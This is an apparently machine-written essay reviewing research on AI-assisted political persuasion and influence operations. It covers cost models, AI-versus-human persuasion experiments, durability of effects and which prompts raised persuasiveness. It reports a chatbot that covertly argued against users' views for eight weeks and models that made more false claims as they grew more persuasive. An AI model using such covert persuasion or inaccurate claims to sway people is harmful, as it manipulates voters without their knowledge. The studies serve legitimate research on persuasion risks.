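# AI Persuasion Misuse: Is Human Judgment or Content Generation the Bottleneck?

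## The stages of a persuasion campaign and the claim about judgment

Political persuasion is the attempt to change what people think, or how they vote, by sending them messages. AI systems can now write those messages, make images and videos to carry them, and converse with recipients, all for very little money. The misuse at issue is propaganda, particularly influence operations, which are organized attempts to shift opinion while hiding who is behind them. AI plainly lets propagandists produce more, but people disagree about whether it makes them more effective. Some think the labour of writing was what limited propaganda, while others think producing more has little effect without someone who knows the audience and can tell a strong message from a weak one.

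Suppose five people want a thousand social media posts to turn voters against a trade treaty. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, used press reports about Russian troll farms (offices that pay staff to post under false names) to estimate that a writer there produces roughly 5 to 25 posts an hour, at an expected cost of $0.44 a post. Writing the thousand posts by hand would therefore take 40 to 200 working hours and cost about $440. A language model, an AI system that writes text, could produce them in an afternoon for between 60 cents and $24, even at 2023 prices. The five would still have no accounts with followers, and they would not know which posts were good, who should see them, or whether reading one would change anyone's mind.

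### From drafts to changed minds

A campaign must go through several stages to shift opinion. Generation, or drafting, produces candidate messages. Selection is choosing which drafts to use. A person can read the drafts and discard some (curation), the campaign can test them on a sample of people, or a model can make the choice. Targeting is deciding which message goes to which person, and a message written for one particular person is personalized. Reach is the number of people who see a message and pay attention to it. The final stage is the message's effect on each of those people.

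Researchers divide persuasion campaigns differently, but in every version much of the campaign happens outside the AI system. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) lists four things a propagandist with a language model needs: a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute what it writes, and an audience open to the message. In *IO Factory* (2026), a simulation of influence campaigns, operators publish content, platform feeds determine what is visible, and users react to it or pass it on. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses an older division by the political scientist John Zaller, in which a voter must receive a message before accepting it.

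Cheap drafting also moves work into the next stage. Suppose a person reviews AI drafts instead of writing posts. Let *w* be the hourly wage, *L* the number of posts a person writes in an hour, *k* how many times faster that person reviews than writes, *c* the machine cost of a draft, and *p* the share of drafts fit to use. A handwritten post costs *w*/*L*. A reviewed one costs (*w*/(*kL*) + *c*)/*p*, because the reviewer goes through 1/*p* drafts for each usable one. Since *c* is tiny, the AI saves money when *k* × *p* is greater than 1. If one draft in four is usable, reviewing must be more than four times as fast as writing.

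Musser found that a highly reliable model could cut the cost of content by up to 70%, and that most of the remaining cost is wages. If one draft in four is usable, the five people with the trade treaty have 4,000 drafts to read, which takes about 33 hours in total at half a minute each. "Usable" here only means fit to post, so a usable post may still persuade nobody.

### Aesthetic and social judgment

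Aesthetic judgment is the ability to tell whether a piece looks, sounds and reads well enough for people to notice and believe it. Clint Watts, who leads Microsoft's work on foreign influence operations, told Breaking Defense (2024) that fully AI-made video mostly did not work yet, and that small fakes tended to do better, such as a real news agency's logo laid over a propaganda video. Choosing to add only a logo was an aesthetic judgment. The tools have since improved, and the choices have become bolder. In May 2026, AI-made videos promoted Spencer Pratt, a former reality television star, against the mayor of Los Angeles, Karen Bass. One cast Pratt as Batman and Bass as the Joker. The filmmaker Charles Curran shared the videos, and Fortune's *Los Angeles may have its own Zohran* (2026) quotes the former Florida governor Jeb Bush calling the Batman video "maybe the best political ad of the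 year". Bush's praise shows that a professional noticed the video, but it isn't evidence of how voters responded.

Social judgment is the ability to tell what a particular audience will accept or be moved by. A post can be well written and still show poor social judgment. Goldstein and colleagues note that some operations were exposed because a fake persona used slang that a real member of the community would not. A striking recent success is Explosive Media, an outlet in Tehran. NUS Middle East Institute's *Iran's Plastic Propaganda Coup* puts the team behind its best-known videos at fewer than ten people. According to *Explosive Media*, a report by RRM Canada, the Canadian government unit that tracks foreign information operations, the outlet began in June 2025 with one-minute videos in Farsi, fronted by human hosts, and few people watched them. On March 7, 2026, in the first weeks of the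 war between the United States and Iran, it switched to AI-made videos in English with Lego-style figures. RRM Canada estimates that at least 83 million users saw one that month, and it cites analysts who attribute the videos' success to their humour and to Lego's worldwide familiarity.

The outlet changed its language, audience, style and tools all at once, during a war, so nobody can tell which change explains its success. Social judgment played some part, since somebody had to guess that toy figures would get war propaganda to people who avoid war news. But 404 Media's *Iran is winning the AI slop propaganda war* (2026) points out that Lego propaganda is not new and attributes the difference to speed and scale, which are matters of content generation. The 83 million figure counts viewers and does not measure how many of them changed their minds.

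### A simple model of the total effect

Three quantities determine how much opinion a campaign shifts:

total opinion shift = people reached × persuasive effect per person × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the five people reach 200,000 voters, that the average message raises opposition to the treaty by half a percentage point, and that 40% of that rise remains on polling day. The campaign then produces 200,000 × 0.005 × 0.40, or 400, extra opponents. Because the three quantities are multiplied, a 10% increase in any one of them, whether reach (to 220,000), effect (to 0.55 points) or lasting share (to 44%), raises the total to 440.

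The bottleneck is therefore the stage where a given amount of extra money or skill would raise the total most. It isn't necessarily the smallest factor, and "smallest" means little anyway, because people, percentage points and shares are in different units. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the group has $1,000 to spend. Advertising would reach 20,000 more people and add 40 opponents. Testing the drafts would find a message with an effect of 0.6 points instead of 0.5 and add 80. Generating another 10,000 drafts that nobody has time to read would add none. Selection is the bottleneck here, so the group should pay for the test.

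In everyday talk, "bottleneck" often refers instead to the factor that is hardest or most expensive to raise. That factor does cap what the campaign can achieve. But if no talent or budget could lift the persuasive effect above half a point, that limit would be a ceiling, and spending the next dollar on trying to raise it would be a poor choice. The claim that people are hard to persuade is usually about a ceiling, so it can be true alongside the claim that campaigns need better judgment, which is about where to spend the next dollar.

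The model treats the three factors as independent, but pushing harder for effect can reduce reach, because people drop a source that seems to be trying to influence them. The model also counts only changed opinions, but some operations aim to distract people from a story or make them distrust everything they read. The quality of any single post matters much less in those operations.

### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

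A persuasive effect is the average difference in opinion between people who got a message and a control group that did not. Researchers assign people to the groups at random so that only the message differs systematically, and they often give the control group a placebo, such as a video on an unrelated subject. Chen and colleagues did this with 5,198 Americans. Some chatted with an AI system that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state tuition at state colleges, some watched a video of a teacher making the case, and the rest watched something unrelated. Both the AI system and the video raised support by about 13 percentage points at first, and about 5 points, a little under 40% of the effect, remained a month later.

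Percentage points work when answers divide into support and everything else. When people answer on a scale, researchers often report the effect in standard deviations instead. The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average, and dividing the effect by it lets researchers compare studies that used different scales.

Two easier ways to measure persuasion are misleading. Chen and colleagues cite research in which people's ratings of how persuasive a message seems rarely match the actual change in opinion. Clicks and shares are also misleading because people share things for many reasons besides being persuaded.

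Most measured effects come from survey experiments, in which researchers pay people to read the message or talk to the chatbot, so reach is fixed at 100%. Many of these studies also record answers minutes later, before any effect can fade, so they measure only the middle factor of the model. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran a survey experiment and a field experiment on the same people. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters use it for everyday tasks. For one group, over eight weeks, the chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) whenever the conversation offered an opening. A control group used the same chatbot without that instruction. A third group did the same, then had a single, openly persuasive conversation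 at the end.

The one open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no version of the question. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved it by 0.034, or about 1 point, with a margin of error that includes zero. Part of the gap arose because four in ten people in the stealth group never encountered a mention of basic income, even after the researchers added features to steer people towards economic topics. But even among people who did get the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark seems to persuade much less than a conversation about the subject.

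A tenfold drop is roughly what experts had expected. When Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video advertisement's survey effect remains in the real world, the median answer was 14%. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, which suggests that the conversion is poorly understood.

### What forecasters expected in 2023

The fullest early forecast is the January 2023 report by Goldstein and colleagues, which grew out of an October 2021 workshop of 30 experts and a collaboration between OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They expected cheap text to draw in more propagandists, favour firms that run campaigns for hire, make campaigns larger, and make tactics such as personalized articles and one-to-one chat affordable. They also thought messages might become more convincing, because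 a model could supply the language and cultural knowledge that a foreign propagandist lacks, and harder to detect, because investigators often catch fake accounts by their copied text and a model could word each message differently.

The authors hedged these claims, writing that an operation's success depends on resources and on getting content in front of its target, and that unreliable models would increase the need for skilled operators, who might be scarce. By November 2025, the forecast had proved right about volume but wrong so far about quality. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a study for the network analysis firm Graphika, found that AI had made influence operations faster and larger while the quality of their content stayed low.

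### Four positions on what holds a campaign back

Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda and co-authored the 2023 report, argued in The Atlantic that content generation was the bottleneck. She described Russian agents who plagiarized and recycled text because writing it took so long, and expected AI to let far less sophisticated operators produce the same output without the telltale repetition. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI models will produce state propaganda, is based on the same premise that the cost and speed of manual writing used to constrain these operations.

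The claim that judgment is the bottleneck comes from people who sell their judgment. In AlterNet's *Political operatives are weaponizing a new tool that could reshape elections forever*, the Democratic strategist Paul Begala grants that AI generates content and saves money, but says "politics is still a human business". Surface's *Taste Is the New Marketing Bottleneck* (2026) describes a commercial marketing team that gets fifty ideas before lunch and then sits for two hours unable to pick one. Both accounts are plausible, but neither provides a measurement.

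Chen and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is reaching people. They ran an advertisement on Meta offering users $1 to talk to a persuasive chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw it, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages.

Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, argue that people are hard to persuade whatever the message. They expect that most people will keep following little political news and that lasting shifts in opinion will remain difficult to achieve at scale. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, add that AI might change little because advertisers and campaigners have already spent generations refining persuasion, and because messages from opposing sides may cancel out.

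Nyhan and colleagues accept that AI loosens limits on production for weaker actors, which is the generation argument restricted to those who started with the least. Their position also limits how much judgment can matter. Skilled choosing helps only if some messages persuade more than others, and how much it helps depends on the spread of message effects, meaning the standard deviation of true persuasive effects across the available messages. If every draft moves people by about the same small amount, even a skilled editor gains little by choosing among them.

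## Written messages: AI drafts compared with human ones

The simplest way to use AI in a campaign is to replace the human writers with it and change nothing else. Researchers have tested this many times with static messages, meaning texts, images or videos that the audience takes in without replying. Some participants read a text by a person, others read an AI text arguing the same point, and a control group reads neither. Comparing the two persuasive effects shows whether AI makes a propagandist's messages more persuasive or only cheaper. The result depends a good deal on who the human writer is.

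### GPT-3 against propagandists and the public

For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues chose six human-written articles of 151 to 308 words that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns probably aligned with Iran or Russia. One claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border. For each topic, the researchers gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, one or two sentences from the original that made its main point, along with three propaganda articles on other subjects to imitate. GPT-3 wrote three articles per topic, and the researchers discarded drafts only for being too long or too short.

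In December 2021, 8,221 American adults read articles on two of the six topics and gave their opinion on the other four without reading anything. Among those who had read nothing about a topic, 24.4% agreed with the propagandists' main claim, compared with 47.4% of those who had read the original article and 43.5% of those who had read a GPT-3 article. The AI articles therefore raised agreement by about 19 percentage points, and the originals by 23. Much of the gap came from a few bad articles. Two of the 18 AI articles never made the intended claim, and the gap shrank when a person removed them. It also shrank when the researchers improved the instructions by correcting the English in the example articles and stating the claim plainly. Agreement then reached 46.4%, which was not significantly different from agreement after the originals.

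Effects of around 20 points are unusually large for a short text. Participants were asked whether they believed an obscure factual claim just after reading an article that asserted it. In Stanford HAI's *The Disinformation Machine* (2024), Goldstein says that such articles might do less to change someone's preferred candidate in a two-party election. The human texts were also mediocre, with typos and grammatical errors, and only 38.7% of their readers found them trustworthy. GPT-3 nearly matched weak writing, but foreign operations had published writing of that kind.

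*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) compared messages written by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with messages written by members of the public. In three experiments in November and December 2022, 4,829 Americans rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading a text. On a public smoking ban, the AI messages raised support by 3.6 points more than a neutral text did, and the human messages by 3.4. On an assault weapons ban, a far more divisive subject, the figures were 1.8 for AI and 2.4 for people. In the third experiment, which had no human writers and covered four policies, including a carbon tax and paid parental leave, AI messages raised support by 3.2 points.

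Bai and colleagues found no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and human writers, but their experiments could not have detected a modest one. On the smoking ban, the margin of error runs from a 1.6-point human lead to a 2.1-point AI lead, and a 2.1-point lead would be more than half the effect of either message.

The AI and human messages seem to have persuaded people in different ways. Readers rated the AI messages' writer as better informed, more logical and less angry, and the human messages' writer as more original and more inclined to tell stories. Of these readers, 94% assumed that a person had written the AI text. In an exploratory analysis, the AI messages had more effect on people who already leaned towards the policy, which suggests that some of the effect came from strengthening existing support.

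### GPT-4 against political consultants

Serious campaigns hire professionals, so comparing AI with members of the public is a weak test. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) recruited consultants from US political firms and gave them essentially the same task as GPT-4, writing a message of under 200 words to persuade a reader of a given position. The positions were for and against vaccine mandates, deportations and the idea that US elections are rigged. The 4,955 readers were split almost evenly between Democrats and Republicans.

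GPT-4's messages beat the consultants' by 3.0 points when arguing for a position and by 2.4 when arguing against one. The whole advantage came from right-leaning messages. GPT-4 led by 4.1 points when arguing that elections are rigged and by 6.3 when arguing against vaccine mandates. GPT-4 and the consultants were about level on left-leaning messages. There were only eight consultants, all Democrats.

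The consultants' right-leaning messages were as long as their others, so there is no obvious sign that they put less effort into them. They may simply have been worse at arguing for things they did not believe. If so, the result matters more for propaganda than for ordinary campaigning, because a troll farm also pays people to argue for things they may not believe, and AI would remove that handicap. But we can't tell from the experiment whether this explanation or one of the others is right. Hackenburg and colleagues add that consultants rarely write in this format, and that they often work in groups or spend weeks on a message. The study therefore compares quick drafts by GPT-4 and by consultants, whereas a professional campaign would develop its messages further.

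### What larger models add

If GPT-3 was roughly level with the public and GPT-4 with professionals, later models might pull far ahead. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* by having 24 models of different sizes write 720 messages on ten US political issues. They showed the messages to a large share of the study's 25,982 American participants in April and May 2024. The smallest model had 70 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The largest were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which were among the best models then available and whose sizes are not public.

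A model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. The effect grew with the logarithm of model size:

change in effect = 1.26 points × ln(new size ÷ old size)

A tenfold increase in model size adds about 2.9 points, so going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters adds as much as going from 70 million to 700 million, although it requires adding a hundred times as many parameters. In direct comparisons, two models with 7 and 13 billion parameters were about as persuasive as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. None of the 24 models was significantly more persuasive than a set of ten human messages that had worked well in earlier research.

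The researchers looked for what made larger models more persuasive. The only reliable predictor of persuasiveness was a basic score from 0 to 3 for whether the text was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the correct side. Length, emotional language and moral language did not predict it. After the researchers accounted for this score, size made no significant difference, and the two largest models both got the maximum score. This suggests a limit to how much extra size can improve a short text, but this part of the analysis is only correlational. The researchers also did not train models to persuade, and models have improved since 2024 in ways other than size.

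This result is still useful to propagandists, who don't need the best model on the market to produce coherent 200-word arguments. Nearly all the models in the test were open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers, where no company can cut off access.

### Tests published in 2026

In more recent experiments, AI has been slightly more persuasive than non-professional writers. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked British adults to write a paragraph of at least 100 words on a political proposition. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o, all in wide use in mid-2025, then wrote its own version of the person's opinion, which the person could edit. In June 2026, another 7,996 people rated their agreement with various propositions before and after reading one of the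 paragraphs. The AI versions shifted their ratings 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than the writers' own paragraphs did.

The gain varied widely around that average. The AI version was no more persuasive when it gave much the same impression of the writer as the original, but it led by 2.9 points when it changed that impression a great deal. AI also changed impressions most when the person's own writing was weakest. It made writers who came across as unconfident seem 18 points more confident, but added less than 3 points for those who already seemed sure of themselves. These findings suggest that AI helps poor writers most and good writers little, although the researchers did not directly test whether the persuasive gain follows that pattern.

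*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) measured donations instead of opinions. Participants read six social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities and divided a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Posts by GPT-4.5 drew 14.2% of the bonus each, compared with 12.7% for posts by 16 students and graduates trained in behavioural science, a relative gain of about 12%. In a comparison with posts by 164 members of the public competing for a $10 prize, the AI posts drew 13.3% each and the human posts 10.5%, a relative gain of about 27%. But everyone had a fixed ten cents and saw all six posts on one page, so some of the AI's gain may have come at the expense of the human posts. The experiment cannot show that total giving would rise if every charity switched to AI.

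| Study | AI model | Human writers | AI lead over humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and colleagues | GPT-3 | Covert propagandists | −3.9 points |
| Bai and colleagues | GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | US public | +0.3 and −0.5 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, model sizes | 24 models | Messages known to persuade | None significantly ahead |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, consultants | GPT-4 | Eight Democratic consultants | +3.0 and +2.4 points |
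| Röttger and colleagues | Three models from 2025 | UK public | +1.4 points |
| Caffier and colleagues | GPT-4.5 | Trained students, then US public | +1.5 and +2.8 points of a bonus |

Newer models do better in the table, but this is weak evidence of a trend because the human writers, topics and measures change from row to row. Leads measured in points can also mislead. A campaign's total effect multiplies each message's effect by other factors, so the percentage gain matters, not the gain in points. A lead of 1.4 points is a 47% gain over a message that moves people by 3 points, but only a 14% gain over one that moves them by 10.

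### The pooled estimate

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants that compared AI and human persuaders directly. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour, with a margin of error from −0.05 to 0.09. This result is usually cited for the claim that AI and people are equally persuasive, but it is less conclusive than it looks.

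If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference is half a point, and the margin of error runs from a human lead of about 1 point to an AI lead of about 2. Short messages on contested policies often move people by only 2 to 4 points, so the pooled result can't rule out an AI advantage that is large relative to those effects. The result also isn't independent of the older experiments, because it includes the GPT-3 propaganda study and the one by Bai and colleagues. It doesn't include the 2026 tests, because the search for studies ended in May 2025.

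The studies also disagree, and about three quarters of the variation between their results reflects real differences rather than chance. Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain it by the type of model, the subject and whether the AI could reply. They found that AI did worse against human persuaders with static messages than in conversations, but they fitted five explanatory terms to only 12 results and warn of overfitting. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) supports this distinction with a direct test, in which AI beat skilled human persuaders.

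### Telling readers that AI wrote the text

AI-written messages would lose some of their persuasive value if people discounted them on learning that an AI wrote them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by OpenAI's GPT-4o about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no information about the author.

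The messages moved opinion by 9.7 points on average. Labeling them as AI or human made no significant difference, although most participants believed the label. The effects of messages with the AI label and with no label differed by 0.1 points. Messages labeled as AI moved opinion about 1 point less than those labeled as human, a gap small enough to be chance. Older participants were an exception, as the AI label reduced the effect on them by about 3 points relative to the human label.

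Chang, Cai and Zhao (2025), in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, found something similar with 480 smokers. Attributing a message to AI instead of human experts made its source seem less credible but changed no other outcome, including intentions to quit. But the messages did not significantly strengthen intentions to quit, so there was little effect for a label to reduce.

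Both experiments labelled an apparently well-meaning author as AI. Neither tested how readers would react if they learned that a foreign government had sent the message, and that reaction might be very different. The experiments do show that knowing a message was written by AI only slightly reduces its persuasiveness, so a labelling law would probably do little to protect people from being persuaded.

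### What the savings can buy

If AI text is exactly as persuasive as the text it replaces, a campaign that uses it pays less for the same result. A campaign's total effect depends on its reach, the effect per person and the share of that effect that lasts, so the campaign gains influence only if it spends the savings on raising at least one of these.

How much it gains depends on how much it was spending on writing. Let *s* be the share of the budget that goes on content, and suppose that AI cuts that cost by 70%, the upper end of Musser's estimate for a highly reliable model. If the campaign puts all the savings into reaching people, at the same price per person as before, its reach grows by a fraction

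0.7*s* / (1 − *s*)

An advertising campaign that spends 10% of its budget on content would reach about 8% more people. An operation that spends 80% on content, as an office full of paid writers might, would reach almost four times as many as before. People who disagree about whether cheap text is transformative or trivial may therefore have different budgets in mind. The calculation overstates the gain for covert operations, because it assumes they can buy extra readers at a constant price.

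Producing more messages does not by itself bring more readers. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the best messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. If so, the savings from AI drafting are better spent on reaching more people than on producing more posts.

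The 2024 propaganda experiment tested a single article, but Goldstein and colleagues point out that a propagandist could use AI to show each person many. There is little evidence that this would add much. In *Dynamic Persuasion* (2025), Baum, Berinsky and colleagues found that the effect of one short article or video can last up to a week. But they estimate that detecting any build-up from several doses would take an unrealistic number of participants, which implies that the build-up is small. The eight-week chatbot experiment by Velez and colleagues found an effect of about one point, which gives little support to a slow build-up either. Repetition can also backfire. In a study of 845 people summarized by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, repeated messages about climate change raised support for action among people with a favorable view of scientific authority and lowered it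 among people without one.

A campaign can repost the same text for free without AI. AI adds varied wording, which may help an operation go undetected for longer, but none of these experiments measures that.

The savings could also go into other work, such as building fake accounts and news sites. If a current model almost always produces something fit to post, the five people with the trade treaty could review a thousand drafts in about eight hours, instead of writing for 40 to 200 hours, and use the time saved to find an audience. The experiments don't show how many extra readers that would bring, because the researchers recruited the readers themselves.

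## Conversation: where the AI chooses its own words

A person who uses AI to draft posts can discard the bad ones. When AI talks with a voter, a person writes only the prompt, which tells the model what to argue for and perhaps how. The model then answers each of the voter's messages, usually within a second, and no one selects or edits the replies.

Dialogue is the hardest test of the claim that human judgment is the bottleneck, because the AI chooses its own words. Most of the experimental evidence suggests that AI does not do badly at persuading people in conversation. If persuasion needed someone who can tell what a particular person will accept, we would expect AI to do badly, since every exchange is a chance to misread the other person and there is no editor to catch the mistake.

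### What conversation adds to a message

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model trying to persuade them, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers gave each model one of eight prompts at random. Participants earned a fixed fee and could leave after two rounds, but the average conversation lasted seven rounds and nine minutes.

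Some participants read a 200-word message by the same model instead. GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points further in conversation than in its message, a gain of 41%, and the larger GPT-4.5 moved it 3.60 points further, a gain of 52%. That works out to about 7 points for a message and about 10 for a conversation. In a conversation, the model can answer objections, and the participant also spends nine minutes with its arguments instead of about one. We can't tell how much of the gain comes from each difference.

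A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect in conversation remained. Chen and colleagues found that about the same share remained after five weeks for both a chatbot and a video, so a conversation's effect seems to start larger and fade at a similar rate.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Larger models were slightly more persuasive in the *Levers* study. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added 1.59 points, but among models that companies had finished training themselves, the gain was only 0.32 points and could have been due to chance. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points because of post-training, the further training a company gives a model after it has learned from a mass of text. By the study's estimate, a hundredfold increase in computing power would add slightly less than 3.5 points.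 Using a reward model to pick the most persuasive of several replies also helped, mainly with open-weight models, while personalization added less than a point.

The eight prompts show what human expertise contributed. The plainest told the model only to "be as persuasive as you can". A prompt telling the model to present facts and evidence beat it by 2.29 points, or 27%, and the next best prompt beat it by 1.37. Two prompts based on persuasion research did worse than the plain one. One asked for moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values. The other asked for deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judging and invites the other person to talk about their experiences. Someone with good social judgment might well have picked either, and would have made the model less persuasive than the plain prompt did.

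The models seem to have persuaded people by piling up factual claims. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in effects across the study's conditions. But the models got less accurate as they got more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI system with web search to check 466,769 claims, after confirming on a sample that its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% were accurate. For the newer version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with the information prompt, compared with 78% with other prompts.

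The persuasion doesn't appear to have come from the false claims. When the researchers told a Llama model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model told to produce many facts runs out of good ones. The researchers estimate an effect of 15.9 points with every setting at its most persuasive, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. Nearly 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate. A covert campaign has less reason to worry about that than a legitimate one.

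### AI against expert persuaders

The *Levers* study compared AI only with other AI, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June 2026, compared it with human persuaders. British participants gave their views on one of ten policy statements, then had a text conversation with either a person or an AI system, without knowing which. The conversations typically lasted six rounds and 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The AI systems, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, all used the information prompt.

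The researchers tried hard to find people who could win. They began with 132 ordinary survey workers, then held a four-round tournament among 1,154 people and invited the most persuasive tenth or so. Next they recruited 56 competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on the policies everyone would argue about, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Finally, the researchers hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

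| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Human skill clearly matters in the table. Compared with ordinary workers, tournament winners moved people 50% more and coached debaters moved them twice as much. But AI, with one fixed prompt and no supervision, moved people by about 13 points, while the best individual, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points. That estimate is adjusted to bring extreme scores closer to the average, because each person held only a couple of dozen conversations. Without the adjustment, three of the 318 individual results were significantly better than AI's, fewer than the 16 or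 so expected by chance alone. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the type of persuader.

Coaching was meant to test whether people could learn to persuade as the AI did. Over two four-hour sessions, 43 of the debaters used a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its prompt. It also showed them how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Afterwards, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. They trailed the AI that competed alongside them in each round by 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 after it.

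### AI at human speed

The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half to do it. AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. To find out whether that mattered, the researchers ran a version of the AI under human limits, with a delay of about 92 seconds before each reply and messages as short as the debaters' own. Models follow length instructions loosely, so the researchers reset the target each day:

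next target = (*E* − *p* × *M*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

Here *E* is the debaters' average message length, *p* is the share of the planned conversations already finished, and *M* is the model's average message length so far. If *E* is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations, its next target is 45 words.

Under these limits, AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. Checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Participants also rated the slower AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it. Those ratings fell nearly twice as far as ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood.

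At the same speed and length, a model that chose its own words did as well as coached champions who chose theirs, which is a problem for the claim that human judgment is the bottleneck. The rest of AI's lead came from writing more. Generation therefore adds persuasive power in conversation as well as saving money. Another 10,000 drafts of a static message have no effect if nobody reads them, but in a conversation the extra text goes to someone who is already paying attention.

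The results still leave some room for human skill. The coached debaters matched the slowed-down AI with less than half as many checkable claims, fewer than five per conversation, which suggests that they chose better claims or used them better. The experiment also disabled copying and pasting, so nobody could insert a prepared paragraph, as a paid propagandist surely would. And it had no group in which a skilled person steered or edited a fast AI, which is where any benefit of adding human judgment to AI generation would show.

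Making more claims does not always make a model more persuasive either. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the *Levers* study's information prompt to newer models. The prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points and Grok 4's from 10.4 to 13.7, but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. GPT-4.1, an older model, also did worse with it. The researchers then had an AI system rate the conversations for ten persuasive techniques. Heavy use of sources and numbers was not associated with larger changes in opinion, but urging the person to act, for example by calling their representative, was strongly associated with them. GPT-5 urged action unusually often when it had no special instructions. These are only correlations, and a model may suggest action mostly to people it has already persuaded.

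The choice of prompt is the main human decision left in an AI conversation, and the GPT-5 result shows how much a poor choice can matter. A campaign that used the best published prompt with GPT-5 would have lost nearly half the effect. The contest with the debaters may therefore have understated what AI can do, because one of the competitors, GPT-5.4, had the same kind of prompt.

### Lasting effects and real actions

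In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants in the expert contest rated the policies again. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI still led by 1.5 points, but this was much smaller than its lead on the day of the conversations. A campaign would need to hold its conversations close to the vote or repeat them, and nobody has yet shown that repeating them maintains the effect.

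Changing someone's survey answer is also easier than getting them to act, so the same team ran a test with real money. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity Save the Children. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Those who talked to the canvassers gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more. When the researchers offered another £1 about four and a half months later, neither group gave detectably more than people who had not heard an appeal.

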